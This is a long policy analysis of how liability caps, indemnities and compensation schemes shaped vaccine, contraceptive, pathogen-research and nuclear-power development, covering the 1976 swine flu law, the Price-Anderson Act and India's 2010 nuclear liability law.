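Early in 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix, New Jersey, died of a flu strain that resembled the one blamed for the 1918 pandemic. President Gerald Ford promised to vaccinate the whole country, but insurers refused to cover the vaccine's manufacturers. The National Academies' *Legislation*, a chapter of Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg's history of the programme, describes the bargaining that followed. The insurers worried less about the vaccine's medical risks than about the cost of defending an incalculable number of spurious claims. Under pressure from Congress they offered some cover at very high prices, but nobody would insure losses above $12.5 million per manufacturer. On July 30 they withdrew that offer. By then the manufacturers had made 100 million doses, which they left unbottled in vats.

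The vaccine manufacturers wanted an indemnity, which Congress disliked. Then a deadly outbreak in Pennsylvania, later named Legionnaires' disease, briefly looked as if it might be swine flu, and a compromise bill began to advance in Congress. *Public Law 94-380* (1976), which Ford signed on August 12, directed injury claims to the federal government instead of the companies. Its stated aims included securing the manufacturers' participation. The government could still recover its costs from a negligent manufacturer, so the companies still had a reason to be careful, which an unconditional indemnity would have removed.

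The pandemic never came, and officials stopped the vaccinations in December after some recipients developed a paralysing nerve disorder. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, found in its *Updated Audit of Selected Aspects of the Swine Flu Program* that by December 1978 people had filed more than 3,000 claims for a total of about $3.2 billion, and that the government had paid 11 of them, for $36,600. Payments later rose far higher but remained a small fraction of the amount claimed.

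This is good evidence that uninsured liability can delay production. The manufacturers did lack insurance. When some of them showed interest in the one complete package on offer, its sponsors couldn't find enough underwriters. The manufacturers may still have been bargaining, since Ford had already promised the vaccine and had no other supplier. The episode provides little evidence about research, though, because the companies already had a vaccine to sell.

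### From lawsuits to no-fault compensation

In the early 1980s, parents brought a wave of lawsuits over childhood vaccines, especially the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis (whooping cough), which they blamed for brain damage. Manufacturers raised its price from well under a dollar a dose to more than $11 by 1986, largely to build reserves against claims. Amy Finkelstein, in *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy* (2004), attributes a large-scale exit of childhood vaccine makers to the lawsuits and reports that their exit raised fears of shortages.

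Congress responded with the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986. An injured child's family must apply to a federal programme before suing. An excise tax on each dose funds the programme, which pays for recognised injuries regardless of fault. The family can reject the programme's decision and sue, but only on limited grounds. According to Finkelstein, successful claimants get considerably less on average than they would in court.

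At first the tax roughly reflected the injuries each vaccine was expected to cause, at $4.56 for a dose containing pertussis vaccine and 6 cents for one against diphtheria and tetanus alone. In 1997 Congress replaced these rates with a flat 75 cents per disease. A manufacturer that makes its vaccine safer therefore pays the same tax as before, much as Michigan's petrol stations once paid the same fee for a new tank as for a rusting one. The tax gives manufacturers no reason to improve their vaccines, though regulators and customers still do.

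Makers of emergency products have stronger protection. Under the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness (PREP) Act of 2005, people can sue the maker of a covered vaccine only for "willful misconduct" (Carrier Management, 2020). In 1976, by contrast, a manufacturer that had merely been careless could still have to repay the government. Senator Edward Kennedy called the 2005 law a "Christmas present to the drug industry". Injured people apply to a separate compensation programme, which had paid nearly $6.5 million on 51 of the 92 claims it found eligible, according to ABC News' *Vaccine Injury Claims Spiked During COVID*. The Act's protection extends to losses from giving or using a product, including in a clinical trial, but would not obviously cover losses from a virus that escaped from the laboratory developing the product.

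At the start of 2026, the 1986 programme still handled claims over routine childhood vaccines, but its future was in doubt. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary and a long-standing critic of the programme, had promised in July 2025 to overhaul it. Claims over COVID-19 vaccines still went to the emergency programme, and the government had extended the liability protection for those vaccines to the end of 2029.

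### Did protection lead to more vaccine research?

Finkelstein studied new clinical trials of vaccines from 1983 to 1999, comparing those before and after three changes in US policy. The 1986 Act reduced manufacturers' liability. The other two were likely to increase sales. In 1991 the government recommended hepatitis B vaccination for every infant, and in 1993 Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, began to cover flu vaccination. Finkelstein used vaccines against 26 other diseases as the comparison.

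Across the three policies together, each affected disease gained about 1.2 new trials a year, compared with about 0.5 trials a year in 1983–86. This combined estimate mixes liability protection with guaranteed demand, but the study's yearly counts allow a rough separation. These are the average numbers of new trials a year before and after each policy:

| Vaccine | Policy | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
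| Pertussis | Liability protection | 0.50 | 2.85 |
| Diphtheria and tetanus | Liability protection | 0.25 | 2.08 |
| Polio | Liability protection | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Measles, mumps and rubella | Liability protection | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Hepatitis B | Recommended for all infants | 0.78 | 2.88 |
| Flu | Medicare coverage | 0.36 | 2.50 |

After subtracting the growth in trials for the comparison diseases, the four vaccines with new liability protection gained an average of about 0.8 trials a year each, while hepatitis B and flu gained about 1.8 each. Demand therefore seems to have had the larger effect. But these figures don't show how the effect of a dollar of reduced liability compares with that of a dollar of expected sales, because Finkelstein found little evidence on how much the Act cut manufacturers' expected costs.

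The whole liability effect came from two groups of vaccines, those for pertussis and those for diphtheria and tetanus. Their counts overlap because Finkelstein usually counted a trial of a combined vaccine once for each disease. Trials of the other two protected vaccines grew no faster than trials in the comparison group. Pertussis vaccine had attracted the most damaging lawsuits, so its makers had the most to gain from protection. It also had the most room for improvement, since very good vaccines already existed for the other three disease groups. Researchers in Japan had developed a pertussis vaccine with fewer side effects. With so few diseases, we cannot tell how much of the increase came from the Act and how much from the science.

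Earlier stages of research changed less, if at all. Finkelstein found no clear increase in new animal trials or patent applications, even after allowing for delays of up to ten years. The animal-trial data are too noisy to rule out an increase about as large as the average rate of 0.46 a year. Still, companies with a vaccine already on the market accounted for almost all the extra human trials in the first three years, which suggests that they were testing candidates they had already developed. Less established companies accounted for a larger share of the increase later.

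The early stages matter most for dangerous research. Testing a shelved vaccine on volunteers may create little new risk for strangers, whereas growing and altering the virus could create a great deal. The vaccine history is fair evidence that liability affects which products companies test and sell, but much weaker evidence that it affects what they do in the laboratory. Work on other diseases kept growing, with no sign that the extra trials displaced it.

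### Who left contraceptive research

Around 1970, at least half a dozen large American drug companies each spent several million dollars a year on contraceptive research. Twenty years later, only Ortho Pharmaceutical still had a significant programme to develop new methods for the American market, according to the National Research Council and Institute of Medicine's *Developing New Contraceptives* (1990). Multinational Monitor (1991), a magazine critical of large corporations, counted at least nine major companies in the field between the early 1960s and the mid-1980s.

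Some of the work continued elsewhere. Investors paid small companies to develop new products, including the Today contraceptive sponge. Ortho and a few European firms financed research at smaller companies. Non-profit organisations such as the Population Council and Family Health International used government and foundation money to run trials, many outside the United States. In the early 1980s, seven specialised organisations spent an estimated $26 million a year on contraceptive development worldwide, more than private industry's $22 million.

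This resembles relocation to actors less exposed to liability, but US federal funding had already been growing since the mid-1960s, before most of the companies left. Between 1973 and 1987, federal and foundation spending on contraceptive development rose from $7.4 million to $13.2 million a year, in 1973 dollars. The increase was probably less than the departed companies had been spending, so much of their research seems to have stopped. A precise comparison is impossible because the National Research Council and Institute of Medicine couldn't get reliable figures for company spending.

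Nobody measured whether the new organisations were more dangerous, either. A non-profit in the United States still had to satisfy the FDA before it tested a new drug on people, so the move could have left the danger per trial much the same.

### Was liability the reason?

The evidence that liability deters companies is strongest for intrauterine devices (IUDs). A.H. Robins made the Dalkon Shield, an IUD that injured many women in the 1970s. Time's *Birth Control* reported that by the mid-1980s the company had spent $490 million on 9,450 lawsuits and faced 6,000 more claims. G.D. Searle sold a different IUD, the Copper-7. It won the four lawsuits it took to court but spent $1.5 million defending them, and sales of the device in 1985 were only $11 million. Searle withdrew the Copper-7 in January 1986. Like DuPont, which stopped supplying the makers of medical implants, Searle gave up a legal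 product that earned too little to justify the cost of defending it.

The biologist Sheldon Segal wrote that claims spread to copper IUDs without scientific evidence that their design was faulty. Segal was not a neutral observer, because he had led the development of Norplant, a contraceptive implant that later attracted lawsuits. But the Institute of Medicine's *Contraceptive Research and Development* (1996) reported that liability insurance for IUDs had become essentially unavailable in the United States, and that companies with approved IUDs had left the market and abandoned contraceptive research altogether.

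Liability explains the broader decline in contraceptive research less well. The National Research Council and Institute of Medicine judged that the drug industry had cut its funding for this research substantially since the mid-1970s, about a decade before Searle withdrew its IUD. Over the same period, the FDA required far more animal testing for contraceptives than for other drugs, including seven-year studies in dogs and ten-year studies in monkeys. Many scientists thought the dog studies were misleading because the FDA required beagles, a breed prone to breast tumours.

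Politics made approval harder still. Members of Congress questioned FDA officials in 1983 over their approval of the Today contraceptive sponge. Many observers thought fear of Congress also contributed to the agency's refusal to approve Depo-Provera, an injectable contraceptive. Officials got little credit for approving a useful contraceptive but could damage the agency's reputation by missing even a small risk.

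In 1987 the FDA dropped the monkey studies and shortened the dog studies to three years. If those tests had been the main obstacle, some of the large companies should have returned to contraceptive research. But in 1999 the Manhattan Institute, a think tank critical of American tort law, still counted only two US companies funding significant research in the field. It blamed liability, but weak profits could also explain this. Companies already sold effective pills, and the Institute of Medicine pointed out that no firm will develop a product without expecting a substantial market.

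Comparisons with other countries also suggest that liability was not the only cause. European firms were less exposed to American juries at home, and Multinational Monitor reported that they were still pursuing new methods, which fits the liability explanation. But funding from other rich countries, where the threat of lawsuits was weaker, had been falling since the late 1970s. The National Research Council and Institute of Medicine concluded that where contraceptives were developed depended much more on social and economic conditions than on differences in regulation. A contributor to the National Academies' *Product Liability and Innovation* (1994) argued that medical benefit mattered far more than liability in drug innovation generally, citing continuing work on birth control.

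Liability was probably the main reason that Searle and others withdrew their IUDs, and one of several reasons that large companies abandoned research. Multinational Monitor suspected that companies emphasised liability to win support for limits on lawsuits. Searle's accounts are better evidence than the industry's general complaints, because they show a specific cost that was large relative to the sales at stake.

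Moving research to a non-profit also gave only partial protection, because a company still had to sell the product. The Population Council developed Norplant, but the drug company Wyeth marketed it in the United States and faced the lawsuits. The Los Angeles Times (1998) reported that eighteen months after the FDA cleared a successor, Wyeth had still not decided whether to launch it there, citing the risk of litigation. Product liability can therefore discourage research even at an organisation that nobody sues, if the research needs a company to sell its results. Many pathogen experiments produce only a published paper, so they need no such company.

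### Why pathogen laboratories pay so little

Laboratories that work on dangerous viruses usually run on public money, and often belong to a government. In the United States, people can sue the federal government for its employees' negligence, but Congress has not allowed strict liability claims against it. The government is also immune from claims over its policy judgements, which might include a decision to fund a risky experiment. Federal employees are personally immune for harm they cause in the course of their work. State universities often share their state's immunity, and many states that do allow claims cap the damages.

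Private universities have no such immunity, but they commonly indemnify their staff, so the scientist who designs an experiment seldom pays damages personally. The university may itself be judgment-proof, and the New York rulings on EcoHealth Alliance make it hard for victims to recover damages from whoever funded the work. Scientists can still lose their reputation, laboratory or health in an accident. This gives them a reason to be careful, but their losses don't grow in proportion to the number of strangers who might fall ill.

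Farquhar and colleagues describe the result as a hidden subsidy. When a virus escapes, most of the losses fall on farmers, patients and disaster agencies, who did not choose the experiment. The funder that chose it weighs the scientific promise against the cost of salaries and equipment, but leaves out the expected harm.

### Putting a price on an experiment

The proposal to add expected harm to the cost of a grant grew out of a dispute over bird flu. In 2012 two research groups, one Dutch and one American, published experiments that had made H5N1 flu transmissible through the air between ferrets. Supporters argued that the work would help scientists recognise a dangerous strain in nature, while opponents feared that it could start a pandemic. The US government commissioned the consultancy Gryphon Scientific to weigh the risks against the benefits. Gryphon quantified the risk of accidents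 but could describe the benefits only qualitatively.

Farquhar and colleagues think this difference is unavoidable. Analysts can break a laboratory pandemic into steps and estimate the chance of each from accident records and models of how diseases spread, but nobody can list in advance what basic research might lead to. Because grant reviewers are used to judging uncertain scientific promise, the proposal asks risk specialists only to put a price on the risk. Reviewers would then decide whether the science was worth its full cost.

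An insurer or a public body could set the price. In the first case, a legislature would make laboratories strictly liable for specified kinds of harm and require them to buy insurance. In the second, the public body would estimate the expected harm and charge the laboratory that amount before the research starts, so no victim would have to prove who caused an outbreak.

The central version also suits deliberate misuse better, because a charge could include the risk in advance. If a terrorist used a published method to make a virus, a court might struggle to decide whether the scientists who published it should pay. Gryphon judged that the risks of misuse were at least as large as those of accidents. Journals were not controlling the problem. In a 2012 survey of 127 life-science journals, none reported refusing a paper on security grounds.

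The main difficulty with insurance is the size of the possible loss. Suppose an experiment has a one-in-a-million chance of starting a pandemic that would cost $10 trillion. Its expected harm is $10 million, which could easily exceed the grant. If the law caps the laboratory's liability at $1 billion, the fair premium for that risk is only $1,000. A $100 billion cap would raise it to only $100,000. Farquhar and colleagues accept that a cap is necessary and want regulators to handle the most extreme risks. But on these figures the premium would hardly affect the funder's choice, so most of the deterrence would have to come from regulation.

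A central charge avoids the cap, but its size depends on the estimated risk. If experts thought the chance was one in 100 million instead, the charge would fall from $10 million to $100,000. Farquhar and colleagues reply that funders already make such estimates implicitly, and that people can at least argue about an explicit number. They also concede that politicians and scientists might press a public body for convenient answers, and that the body, unlike an insurer, would have no profits at stake to give it a reason to resist.

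To save paperwork, they suggest setting one price for each broad category of experiment. That would discourage the riskiest categories, but a laboratory that improved its containment would pay the same as one that didn't. The charge would reduce the amount of risky work but give laboratories little reason to take more care, so even a modest shift of work to more hazardous laboratories could cancel the gain.

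Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a country that charged for risk might lose the research to countries that didn't, but they expect many scientists to stay because they want to work at the best laboratories. They offer no data on this. It is plausible for an established scientist with a large team and expensive equipment, but less so for a young researcher choosing where to start. They also propose that leading journals demand proof of insurance before publishing certain kinds of work. This would affect scientists in any country who wanted to publish in those journals, but not military or commercial laboratories that keep their results secret.

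Universities would also object to a new cost. The proposed answer is to increase research budgets by about the same amount, so that spending shifts towards safer projects without shrinking overall. The government would pay more in grants but should expect to pay less for disasters.

### When the government withdraws the money

The United States has restrained pathogen research mainly by controlling grants. In October 2014 it paused funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals. It ended the pause in December 2017 and had the health department review each such proposal. A broader policy, issued in May 2024 and due to take effect a year later, did not cover privately funded work.

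On May 5, 2025, the day before a 2024 federal policy on risky pathogen research was due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order to replace it. The order ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more harmful or transmissible, in China and other "countries of concern", and in any country without adequate oversight. It also paused federally funded research of this kind in the United States until officials wrote a new policy. An institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life-science grants for up to five years. For research without federal money, the order only directed officials to develop a strategy for governing it.

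None of these measures is a liability rule. A laboratory can lose its grant under them even if its experiment would have harmed nobody, and they don't require a laboratory that followed every condition to compensate victims if a virus escapes. A funding ban is also more certain than a lawsuit, which may never come. Scientists who abandon an experiment because they lost its funding might not abandon it over a small chance of paying damages.

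Despite the restrictions, a private donor or a foreign government could pay for an experiment that the US government won't fund, and the 2012 flu papers show that laboratories outside the United States could already do such work. The 2025 order blocks American funding for laboratories abroad with weaker oversight, but it can't stop a foreign government from hiring the scientists.

The argument that American restrictions have driven this research abroad rests mainly on those incentives, not on projects traced from one country to another. The best-known foreign example, EcoHealth Alliance's federal grant for coronavirus research with the Wuhan Institute of Virology, began in mid-2014, several months before the pause, so the pause can't have caused that collaboration. A better test would check whether the scientists whose grants the government paused in 2014 changed subject, found another funder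 or moved, and whether foreign laboratories then took up the same experiments.

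## The history of nuclear liability caps and government indemnity

The companies that planned America's first nuclear power stations wanted protection from lawsuits before they would run a reactor. They were private and wealthy, whereas most laboratories that study dangerous viruses belong to public bodies that victims can rarely sue. To attract the companies to this dangerous work, Congress deliberately weakened liability through the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limits what anyone can owe after a nuclear accident and settles in advance who will pay.

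### Why the companies wanted protection

Before 1954 the US government owned the country's reactors and carried the risk itself. A new law then let private companies build reactors but did not help them with liability for accidents. *The Structure of Atomic Regulation*, an official history from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes how Francis McCune of General Electric warned Congress that an accident could do more damage than any contractor or insurer could pay for. Insurance executives who studied the government's records in 1955 thought a catastrophe was unlikely but could be worse than anything else known in industry.

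By May 1956 the insurers had formed three pools that together could provide $60–65 million of cover for each plant, although they had never offered any other American industry more than $15 million. The nuclear companies worried mainly about losses above that amount. Staff at the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated the industry, thought such losses were too unlikely for anyone to calculate their probability in a way that insurers could use.

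It is harder to tell whether the companies would have stayed out. Time reported in 1956 that industry had committed more than $150 million to five nuclear plants but had not started building any, and blamed the lack of insurance. But in January of that year an expert panel had told Congress that insurance would not delay any substantial work for another two or three years. Consolidated Edison, a New York utility, had said in 1955 that it would go ahead anyway. In March 1956, days after two congressmen introduced bills to protect the industry, the company said it would build its reactor but not load the fuel until somebody solved the insurance problem. It may have learned more about the danger or seen that Congress was willing to help.

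James Ramey, a congressional staff director, suggested limiting the government's indemnity to $500 million because that was halfway between zero and a billion. Nobody based the figure on an estimate of the risk. Senator Clinton Anderson agreed to it, doubting that Congress would pass "a blank check". The Atomic Energy Commission's staff had preferred an unlimited indemnity, because any limit would be arbitrary and might leave victims without full compensation. Under the Act, private insurance paid first and the government then paid up to $500 million more. The Act capped total liability for an accident at $560 million.

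### Who would pay for an accident today

In 1975 Congress began to replace the government's share, for large reactors, with a charge on the whole industry. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) gives the current amounts for reactors of at least 100 megawatts, which include every commercial reactor in the United States:

| Layer | Who pays | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance | The insurer of the site where the accident happened | $500 million |
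| Charge after the accident | The owners of all 95 covered reactors, at up to $158.0 million per reactor | $15.0 billion |
| Surcharge | The same owners, at 5% of the charge | About $0.75 billion |
| Anything above about $16.3 billion | Whoever Congress decides | Not fixed |

Suppose an accident does $10 billion of damage to the public. The plant's insurer pays the first $500 million. The owners of the 95 reactors split the other $9.5 billion equally, at $100 million per reactor, so the owner of the damaged plant pays no more per reactor than the other owners. The law limits these payments to $24.7 million per reactor a year, so some victims could wait four years for their money.

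If the damage exceeds the cap, the Act commits Congress to take whatever action it thinks necessary to compensate the public, but sets aside no money for this. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, in which three reactors released radiation, did more than $90 billion of damage to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the cap for a similar American accident would be $47.8 billion, since each reactor would count separately.

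No American accident has reached the second layer. The worst was at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where a reactor partly melted down in 1979. Insurers had $140 million available at the time. They paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

The Act also channels liability indirectly. Victims can still sue a company that supplied a faulty part, but the plant's insurance and the industry charge pay on the supplier's behalf. Even companies with no connection to the plant are protected. The Department of Energy's *Price-Anderson Act Report to Congress* (2023) recounts an example that a witness gave at the Senate's 1957 hearings, in which an airline neglects an engine and its plane crashes into a reactor. The airline would be protected too. International treaties go further and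 make the operator the only party that victims can sue, although India's 2010 law left suppliers exposed. In return for the Act's protection, the operator must give up most of its legal defences after a severe release, which in effect makes it strictly liable up to the cap.

Congress originally expected the Act to last ten years but has renewed it repeatedly, most recently in 2024. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, can now extend the Act's protection to new reactors until the end of 2065. Reactors already covered keep the protection for as long as they run.

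### Universities, small reactors and government laboratories

Congress protected research reactors more generously than commercial ones. A non-profit university doesn't have to insure its research reactor, because the government indemnifies it for damages above $250,000, up to $500 million. So even a university that could afford to pay much more has almost no money at stake in a lawsuit.

North Carolina State College was already running a research reactor in 1955, two years before the Act provided this protection. It had less reason than General Electric to wait, because it had fewer assets to lose and its reactor was far smaller than a power station's.

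Government indemnity also covers small commercial reactors. A plant with six of NuScale's 77-megawatt reactors would need at most $74 million of insurance and would owe nothing towards an accident elsewhere. The government would pay for damage above the insurance, up to the old limit of $560 million. A single reactor with the same output would need $500 million of insurance and could owe another $165.9 million towards an accident elsewhere. The rule gives companies a financial reason to build several small reactors instead of one large one, whether or not that is safer. The NRC has been studying whether to require more coverage for small reactors.

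The most complete protection goes to the companies and universities that run laboratories and weapons plants for the Department of Energy. They pay no premium. The department covers all their liability up to $16.6 billion per accident, even if the contractor caused the accident through gross negligence or wilful misconduct. Under the swine flu law of 1976, by contrast, the government could recover its costs from a careless vaccine maker.

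One claim arose in May 2019, when a subcontractor working for the operator of Los Alamos National Laboratory accidentally broke open a sealed radioactive source in a research building at the University of Washington. Only a small amount of caesium escaped, but more than 200 researchers and staff had to move out. The accident cost about $150 million, roughly twice what insurers paid after Three Mile Island. A small subcontractor might well have been unable to pay that much.

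Scientists doing similar nuclear research could have full protection or none, depending on how the government pays for the work. If the department hires a university to run a laboratory, it must indemnify the university. If it gives the university a grant for work in the university's own building, it generally doesn't, because it has little involvement in the work and gets no direct benefit from it. In the EcoHealth rulings, too, a funder that stayed uninvolved had no duty to the victims.

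### Fines in exchange for indemnity

In 1988 Congress made the indemnity for the Department of Energy's contractors compulsory and raised it from $500 million to $9.43 billion. GAO's *DOE's Nuclear Safety Enforcement Program Should Be Strengthened* (1999) reports that in exchange Congress let the department fine contractors that broke its nuclear safety rules. The fines restored some of the financial pressure that the indemnity had removed, and the department could impose them before an accident hurt anyone. The exchange doesn't prove, however, that the indemnity had made contractors careless.

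Congress exempted from fines seven contractors at research laboratories, including the universities of California and Chicago, and the Department of Energy later exempted all other non-profit educational institutions. Legislators feared that universities would leave the field if a fine could reach their assets. The institutions doing the research were also fully indemnified.

Fines began in 1996. By February 2001 the department had assessed $5.5 million but could not collect about $1.8 million of it because of the exemption, according to the GAO testimony *Views on Proposed Legislation on Civil Penalties for Nuclear Safety Violations* (Jones, 2001). The University of California, which ran the Los Alamos laboratory, did not pay the largest uncollected fine, $605,000, which followed an accident there that exposed eight workers to airborne plutonium. The accident was among the ten worst of its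 kind in the country in over forty years.

Contractors also adjusted to the threat of fines. After a separate law made universities pay for security violations, the University of California in its next contract took more of its fee as a guaranteed amount and less as a reward for running the laboratory well. This protected its income, and Jones reported that the extra liability was the reason for the change.

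Congress ended the exemption in 2005 and capped a non-profit contractor's fines at one year's fees. Universities did not leave en masse, as had been feared. Three universities and a university association were still running national laboratories in 2021. This shows that universities will accept a small, capped penalty, but not that they would accept liability for an accident.

The Department of Energy argues that indemnity makes its sites safer, because without it the best contractors would refuse the work. This is an argument about relocation, since the department might have to hire judgment-proof firms if wealthy ones left. GAO's *Impacts of the Price-Anderson Act on Nuclear Research and Development* (1981) found that industry was still unwilling to accept the risk of a catastrophe without protection. But the department does not compare safety at contractors with and without indemnity.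 It could also have kept good contractors with a less generous promise, such as one that excluded wilful misconduct.

### How much is the cap worth?

Critics call the cap on commercial reactors a subsidy. Its value is the expected damage that the owners would otherwise have to pay for. If $p(x)$ is the chance that a reactor does more than $x$ dollars of damage in a year, $C$ is the cap and $M$ is the worst possible damage, the expected damage above the cap is

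$$\int_C^M p(x)\,dx.$$

Nobody can observe $p(x)$ for very large accidents. In *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, Dubin and Rothwell (1990) fitted a curve to what insurers charged for the first $160 million of cover and the NRC's estimate of the chance of a worst-case accident, then used it to estimate the damage in between. They valued the subsidy at $60 million per reactor a year for the years before 1982, when the limit was $560 million, and at most $33 million in 2001 dollars under the higher limit that Congress set in 1988.

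In a comment on that paper, Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998) found that Dubin and Rothwell had misread the insurance contracts and overstated the subsidy by a factor of four to ten. That would reduce $33 million to between $3 million and $8 million. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office put the subsidy at about $600,000 per reactor a year, less than 1% of the cost of electricity from a new plant. By then the industry's own cover had passed $10 billion, which left less damage above the cap.

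The estimates also vary because they depend on how quickly accidents become less likely as the damage grows, and there are no data on the largest accidents. Suppose a reactor has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of doing more than $500 million of damage, and the worst accident would cost $500 billion. If damage ten times as large is ten times less likely, the expected damage above today's cap of $16.3 billion is about $170,000 a year. If it is only about three times less likely, the expected damage above the cap is $2.6 million a year. An insurer that covers only the first $500 million could hardly tell which assumption is right.

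Anthony Heyes, one of the economists who made the correction, later wrote in the magazine Regulation (2002) that neither paper's estimate was precise. Their method assumes the insurer knows the true odds and has set the premium accordingly, but Heyes thought nobody knew them. The article also suggests the subsidy is worth 2 to 3 cents per kilowatt-hour, which doesn't fit its other figures. A large reactor produces about 8 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so even a subsidy of $33 million a year would come to only 0.4 cents per kilowatt-hour.

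All of these estimates assume that, without the Act, owners would insure against the full damage. An owner might instead buy only some insurance and go bankrupt after a large accident. *Quantifying the Price-Anderson "subsidy"*, a post on the pro-nuclear blog Atomic Insights, reports that Rothwell later made this point and concluded that the public was better protected with the Act than without it.

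Suppose a company owns a reactor worth $3 billion and has $2 billion in other assets, and an accident destroys the reactor and does $100 billion of damage to the public. Without the Act, victims could collect the $2 billion and whatever insurance the company had bought. With the Act, they could collect more, $16.3 billion, but the company would pay only $165.9 million of it instead of losing its remaining $2 billion.

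That depends on the owners of the other 94 reactors also being able to pay. Some reactors belong to limited liability companies, which could be judgment-proof, like the chemical subsidiaries. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* examined the insurance rules for such plants.

### Did protection produce more risk?

Critics of the Act make two claims. The first is that it led companies to build reactors they would not otherwise have built. The Congressional Research Service considers the cap crucial to the start of the commercial industry, and the industry still calls it a condition for building new plants. The industry has an interest in saying so, and the federal government also helped nuclear power in other ways, such as by taking responsibility for its waste. Still, the Act probably increased the number of reactors, since that was one of its aims.

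The other claim is that owners take less care. In the example above, suppose a precaution reduces the yearly chance of the accident by 1 in 10,000. The precaution is worth more than $10 million a year to society, because it avoids $100 billion of damage to the public as well as the loss of the plant. Leaving insurance aside, it is worth $500,000 to the company without the Act, since the accident would cost the company everything it owns. With the Act it is worth about $317,000, nearly all of it for the reactor itself. The cap weakens the company's incentive by more than a third, but even without the cap the precaution would be worth less than a twentieth as much to the company as to society.

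Because of this gap, most of the pressure for safety has to come from regulators. Insurers recognised this in the 1950s, when they told the Atomic Energy Commission that reactors would become insurable only if every licence required strict safety standards. Regulation can compensate for weak liability only where inspectors can see what operators do. In a Canadian lawsuit over a similar cap, the economist Ralph Winter pointed to a memo showing that Ontario's nuclear utility still had discretion over safety and looked for cheaper alternatives. Winter was confident that the cap made accidents more likely but would not say by how much.

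There is no comparison group for estimating the effect of the liability cap. Virtually every private power reactor in the United States has operated under both the Price-Anderson Act and a federal licence. When the authority to cover new reactors lapsed in 2002, existing reactors kept their cover, so the lapse did not create a group of unprotected plants. The Fukushima disaster happened in Japan, which did not cap operators' liability, but a single accident can't show what difference a cap would have made.

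The Department of Energy's contractors have had a fuller indemnity, but its sites are a less useful comparison than that suggests. Some are badly contaminated, which secrecy, wartime urgency and the lack of an outside regulator could explain without the indemnity. Many of the sites made weapons under the supervision of the same department that wanted them, and the releases at Hanford in Washington State began in 1943. American Nuclear Insurers, the only pool that sells nuclear liability cover in the United States, has refused to insure the contractors because of the sites' history.

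### Did shared liability make owners watch each other?

Defenders of the Act argue that the shared charge gives every owner a reason to care about safety at the other owners' plants, an argument that also appears in proposals to copy the nuclear model for AI. *Risk Subsidies and the Future of Nuclear Power in the U.S.* (2016), from the environmental law blog Legal Planet, argues instead that pooling removes any incentive for owners to consider the particular hazards of their own plants.

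Both effects follow from the same arithmetic. Suppose each of the 95 reactors has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that uses up the whole industry charge. The owner of one reactor would then expect to pay about $1.5 million a year, of which only about $16,000 comes from the risk at its own plant, so it has a strong interest in how the others behave. But if it paid to halve the risk at one other plant, it would save itself only about $8,000 a year, while the industry as a whole would save $750,000. No owner would do much inspecting alone, so mutual monitoring needs a joint organisation.

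The industry created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979 to inspect plants and report its findings to their chief executives. The shared charge of up to $5 million per reactor had existed since 1975, but the owners created no such body until after Three Mile Island, which suggests that the accident mattered more than the charge. The accident had shown them that one badly run plant could turn the public and the regulators against all the others.

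Insurance gave the Institute some extra influence over reactor owners. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the owners' mutual insurer, has considered the Institute's evaluations when setting premiums. However, it insures the owners' plants, not harm to the public. The NRC now requires at least $1.06 billion of this insurance at each site, a rule it added after Three Mile Island because it feared that owners could not afford to clean up their reactors. The clean-up there cost about $1 billion, many times what the neighbours received. Owners would therefore have had good reason to monitor each other's plants through a mutual insurer even if they had not been liable for harm to the public.

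The liability insurers also have a reason to inspect, since they could lose $500 million at a single site. Their average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025. That is small compared with the cost of running a nuclear plant, so a discount for good behaviour is unlikely to influence operators much by itself.

The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, including those on operator training and control-room design. The new rules and the Institute's inspections reached the whole industry within a few years of each other, so later safety improvements can't be attributed specifically to either one, or to the shared charge. The history does show that competitors will inspect each other when an accident at one plant threatens them all.

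## Cases in which the work could cross a border

If liability drives risky work abroad, the effect should appear in two cases from India, where those made liable could avoid the country. In 2010 India exposed the suppliers of its nuclear reactors to claims, and foreign suppliers could choose not to sell there. In 2013 it made the sponsors of clinical trials, the companies and agencies that pay for them, compensate injured volunteers, and those sponsors could run their trials in many other countries. An American utility, by contrast, can't move its reactor abroad to escape a liability rule, and under the Price-Anderson Act the industry pays on its suppliers' behalf.

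### Reactor suppliers in India

From the 1960s until 2010 the Indian government indemnified every supplier to its nuclear plants, according to CSTEP's *Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage Act, 2010* (2019). A 2008 agreement with the United States opened the market to foreign firms, and India planned to add 40 gigawatts of pressurised water reactors.

India's Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage Act of 2010 made the operator of a large reactor pay victims up to 15 billion rupees, about $170 million at recent exchange rates. The operator could then recover that money from a supplier whose defective equipment had caused the accident. TERI's *Don't waver now on nuclear liability* (2013) explains that international practice allowed this only if the contract provided for it or the supplier had meant to cause damage.

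India's state nuclear operator negotiated with the American firms General Electric and Westinghouse and the French firm Areva, but all the talks stalled, the Deccan Herald reported. According to CSIS's *Back in Play*, foreign vendors considered the legal risk commercially unviable. An insurance pool created in 2015 didn't change their minds, because they worried about the cost of cover and the liability that would remain.

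The operator could not recover more than it had paid, so this part of the risk was small compared with the price of a reactor. But another section of the Act preserved claims under other laws, and suppliers feared that victims might use it to sue them directly, perhaps in foreign courts. India's Ministry of External Affairs insisted that the section gave victims no such right. The suppliers apparently reacted to a liability they couldn't put a limit on, much as DuPont stopped selling to implant makers even though it won every trial.

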